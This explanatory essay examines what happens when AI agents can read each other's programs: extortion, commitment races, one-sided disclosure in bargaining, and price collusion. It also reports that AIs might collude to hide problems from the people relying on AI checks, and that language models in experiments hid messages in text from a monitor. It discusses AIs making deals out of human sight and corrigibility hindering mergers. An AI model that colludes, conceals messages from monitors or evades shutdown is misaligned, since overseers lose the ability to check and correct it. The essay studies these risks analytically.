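| Share of predictions that are right | A's average gain | Bs' average loss | Average amount destroyed |
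|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than guessing) | 0 (A makes no threats) | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 24 | 22.4 |
| 90% | 9.4 | 15 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 12 | 12 | 0 |

When A's tool for reading Bs is 60% accurate, most of the Bs that A threatens refuse, but enough pay to give A a small profit. As the tool improves, A makes fewer mistakes and destroys less. With perfect accuracy, A destroys nothing, but it also finds every B that will pay. The Bs are still worse off than when A could not read them.

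If agent B would otherwise pay when agent A threatens it, B can protect itself by committing to refuse, since A gains nothing by threatening an agent that it knows won't pay. But A has to see B's commitment before A commits to the threat.

### When only one side is readable

Suppose a seller would accept £60 for a machine that is worth £100 to a buyer. If neither can read the other, they usually settle on £80, but one negotiation in five fails because one of them holds out too long. Each gains £16 on average. If both were readable, they could split the £40 surplus evenly every time and gain £20 each.

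If only the seller is readable, the buyer can offer £61 and refuse to move, so the seller gains £1 and the buyer £39. A seller that becomes readable first gives up £15 per deal until the buyer follows, and the buyer has no reason to follow because its gain would drop from £39 to £20. Both would be better off if they both became readable, but each has a reason to wait for the other, so they would need to switch together or use conditional disclosure.

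The risk is greater when inspection exposes an agent's flaws as well as its prices. A seller that gets a bad price can recover on the next deal, but an agent that becomes readable before its rival does may not get another chance, because the rival could use what it learns to attack at once.

Being the only readable party can also be an advantage. If the buyer reads that the seller's program rejects anything below £95, the buyer can pay £95 and gain £5, or walk away and gain nothing. As Hammond and colleagues note, being able to commit generally strengthens an agent. The seller therefore loses if it reveals only the lowest price it would accept, but gains if it reveals a binding commitment to refuse anything below £95. A visible commitment to be generous is riskier, because others can plan around it. Hammond and colleagues give the light-hearted example of the restaurant chain Red Lobster,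 whose "Endless Shrimp" deal was partly blamed for its bankruptcy.

### Races to commit first

The buyer could do just as well by showing first that its own program never pays more than £65. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this can push agents to bind themselves as early as possible. Being first depends less on time than on what each agent knows when it commits. Both would do better if they learned more before deciding, but an agent that looks before committing can only respond to what the other has done, so each gains by committing while it still knows very little. Kokotajlo tells of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, though she had no way to bind herself to do it.

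Agents that only want to be fair can end up in the same trouble. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. Suppose A could use all of a prize of 100, while B could use only 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives each 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to fight for 67 and B for 50, they will fight, although neither set out to exploit the other.

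Serious threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo argues that this may not hold for AIs, because an AI could bind itself just by altering its code, reputation may restrain it less, and some AIs may be harder to punish.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks only foolish agents would get caught in these races. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing, and one of them considers $5 each fair. If the other demands $6, Yudkowsky would have the first agent accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than $5 on average, so the other agent gains nothing by making it. The policy deters only agents that know about it, so legibility helps here. If the other agent sincerely believes $6 is fair, the two agents lose the deal about one time in six instead of every time.

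Dai did not know how to turn this answer for one simple game into a general method, and Yudkowsky agreed that a basic problem remained unsolved. Kokotajlo has suggested that an agent could test every action it considers and reject those that would let others exploit it. But a rival with a copy of the agent and plenty of computing power could search for demands that pass the test.

Agents that can read each other could also make their commitments depend on each other's. In the dispute over $100, A might lock in a demand for $60 but accept $40 if B has also locked in $60, which avoids a fight. But DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, points out that the other side can exploit this flexibility. Once B sees that A will back down, B locks in $60 and gets it. A may therefore prefer an unconditional commitment, which brings back the danger of a fight.

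A renegotiation program avoids rewarding B in this way. It keeps its original demand, but if the demands clash and the other side also has a renegotiation program, both switch to a less destructive outcome. In DiGiovanni's example, two agents disagree about what values to give a successor. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and the agent demanding 80% would set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, both still try to take over, but nobody uses the device, and neither agent gains a concession by demanding more.

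Making conflict cheaper can encourage agents to demand more. In the equilibrium of the $100 dispute where both agents follow the same strategy, each locks in its $60 demand half the time and gets $45 on average. Suppose renegotiation cuts the cost of a clash from $20 to $5 each, so that each agent gets $45 instead of $30 when they clash. Locking in is then better whether the other agent waits ($60 instead of $50) or locks in ($45 instead of $40), so both always lock in, and each gets $45, no more than before. DiGiovanni expects agents to join such schemes only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands, and says it is still an open question how they would define that condition.

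Clifton suggests adding further layers of bargaining, so that if two commitments clash, another procedure takes over. Agents could also agree that no commitment binds until a waiting period has passed, giving each a chance to withdraw. The delay would prevent some accidents, but it could create a new contest over who withdraws.

### Deals at other people's expense

Cooperation between two agents does not necessarily benefit anyone else. Duclaux and colleagues found that transparency could increase cooperation, but their games had no third party. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two petrol stations, cooperating could mean keeping prices high. If both stations used DUPOC, they would keep prices high, and drivers would pay more for petrol.

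Hammond and colleagues describe evidence that pricing software can already collude. German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with competition. The algorithms used past prices, the weather and information about competitors, and did not need to read each other's code. Legibility could make such collusion more stable, because each station could check that the other would match a high price before raising its own.

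Collusion could also defeat safety methods that use one AI to check another. If the two can read each other, they might agree to hide a problem from the people relying on the check. Making their communication readable to people may not prevent this. In experiments by Motwani and colleagues (2024), summarised by Hammond and colleagues, language models hid messages in ordinary text that an equally capable monitor was reading. GPT-4 got a message through undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. The models succeeded significantly more often when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked. Both models are several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current systems would do.

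### Whether people would keep their protections

Dai argued in his 2019 post that easy coordination between AIs could undermine the laws that protect people and people's ability to shut AIs down.

The economist Robin Hanson compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need a country that respects their property. If robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with people, people could live well under it. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep the peace with each other, so they would have no reason of their own to maintain the laws that protect people. Efforts to preserve today's legal institutions would then probably be futile.

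This conclusion is strongest if AIs can merge completely. AIs that can only trade single assets through delegates would still need a way to settle remaining disputes, which might also protect people. If the merging AIs faithfully serve their owners, the merged system would also reflect the owners' interests. People with no AI to represent them would be the most exposed.

A commenter on Dai's post compared people's position to that of the nations Europeans colonised. European powers fought each other constantly, yet they divided much of Africa and Asia among themselves more or less peacefully. A nation that expected the rules these powers used with each other to protect it would have made a disastrous mistake. Another commenter pointed out that the powers could not keep the peace with one another. This suggests that AIs might shut people out of their agreements and still fail to resolve their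 own conflicts.

Dai argued that a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people turn it off or change how it works, would seemingly be unable to merge with an AI that is not corrigible, or not in the same way. The other AI would risk losing everything it had contributed if people could shut down the merged system, and the corrigible AI would have given up its corrigibility if they could not. Dai concluded that a safety method could make an AI less competitive by preventing it from merging.

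Whether a merger is impossible depends on the alternatives. In the dispute over $100, each side expects $30 from a fight. Suppose B would get $50 from a merged system but would lose it all if people shut the system down, which happens with probability h. The merger is then worth $50(1 − h) to B, which is more than $30 if h is below 40%. B might therefore accept a corrigible partner, especially if the merged system would return B's resources in a shutdown. But B would still prefer an AI it could merge with without that risk, so Dai's point about competition holds in a weaker form.

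A commenter who summarised the post for an AI alignment newsletter expected less dramatic change, because most technologies have not disrupted long-term trends in how people resolve conflicts. They thought cooperation had been increasing for centuries and that AI would probably continue this trend gradually. Dai replied that designers can search for better coordinators than evolution produced. If the change is gradual, courts and legislatures will have more time to adapt, but they will still struggle to police deals between AIs if people cannot read them.

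### Legible to everyone or only to other AIs

If AIs can read one another but people cannot read them, the AIs may settle their own disputes without people being able to tell what they agreed. Goldstein sees a danger of war in AI systems that people cannot interpret, and such agreements would not reduce it. They could even increase it if rival AIs started acting together against people.

Competition may favour agents that other AIs can read but people cannot. A machine reader may not need the named concepts or short programs that make a system readable to people, so an agent designed without them might lose less capability. Owners who want only agreements with other AIs would have little reason to include them.

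Designs that everyone can read would help regulators find price agreements and let people check what an AI is offering them. They would also help extortionists choose their targets. Because AIs could make deals far faster than people can read them, people would probably need other AIs to do much of the checking, which would bring back the risk of collusion.

An agent could instead show different things to different readers. Petrol stations could give their pricing programs to a competition authority but not to each other. The authority could then look for collusion, but the stations could not use the programs to verify that the others were colluding. A seller's agent could keep its reservation value secret but let a court read its contracts. Hammond and colleagues recommend research on ways to monitor agents without exposing private information. They also suggest unique identifiers for agents,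 which would let others build a record of how each one behaves.

If an AI is going to become harder for people to read, the best time to ask it to accept inspection is while they can still check whether it has bound itself to do so, because its promise is most believable then.
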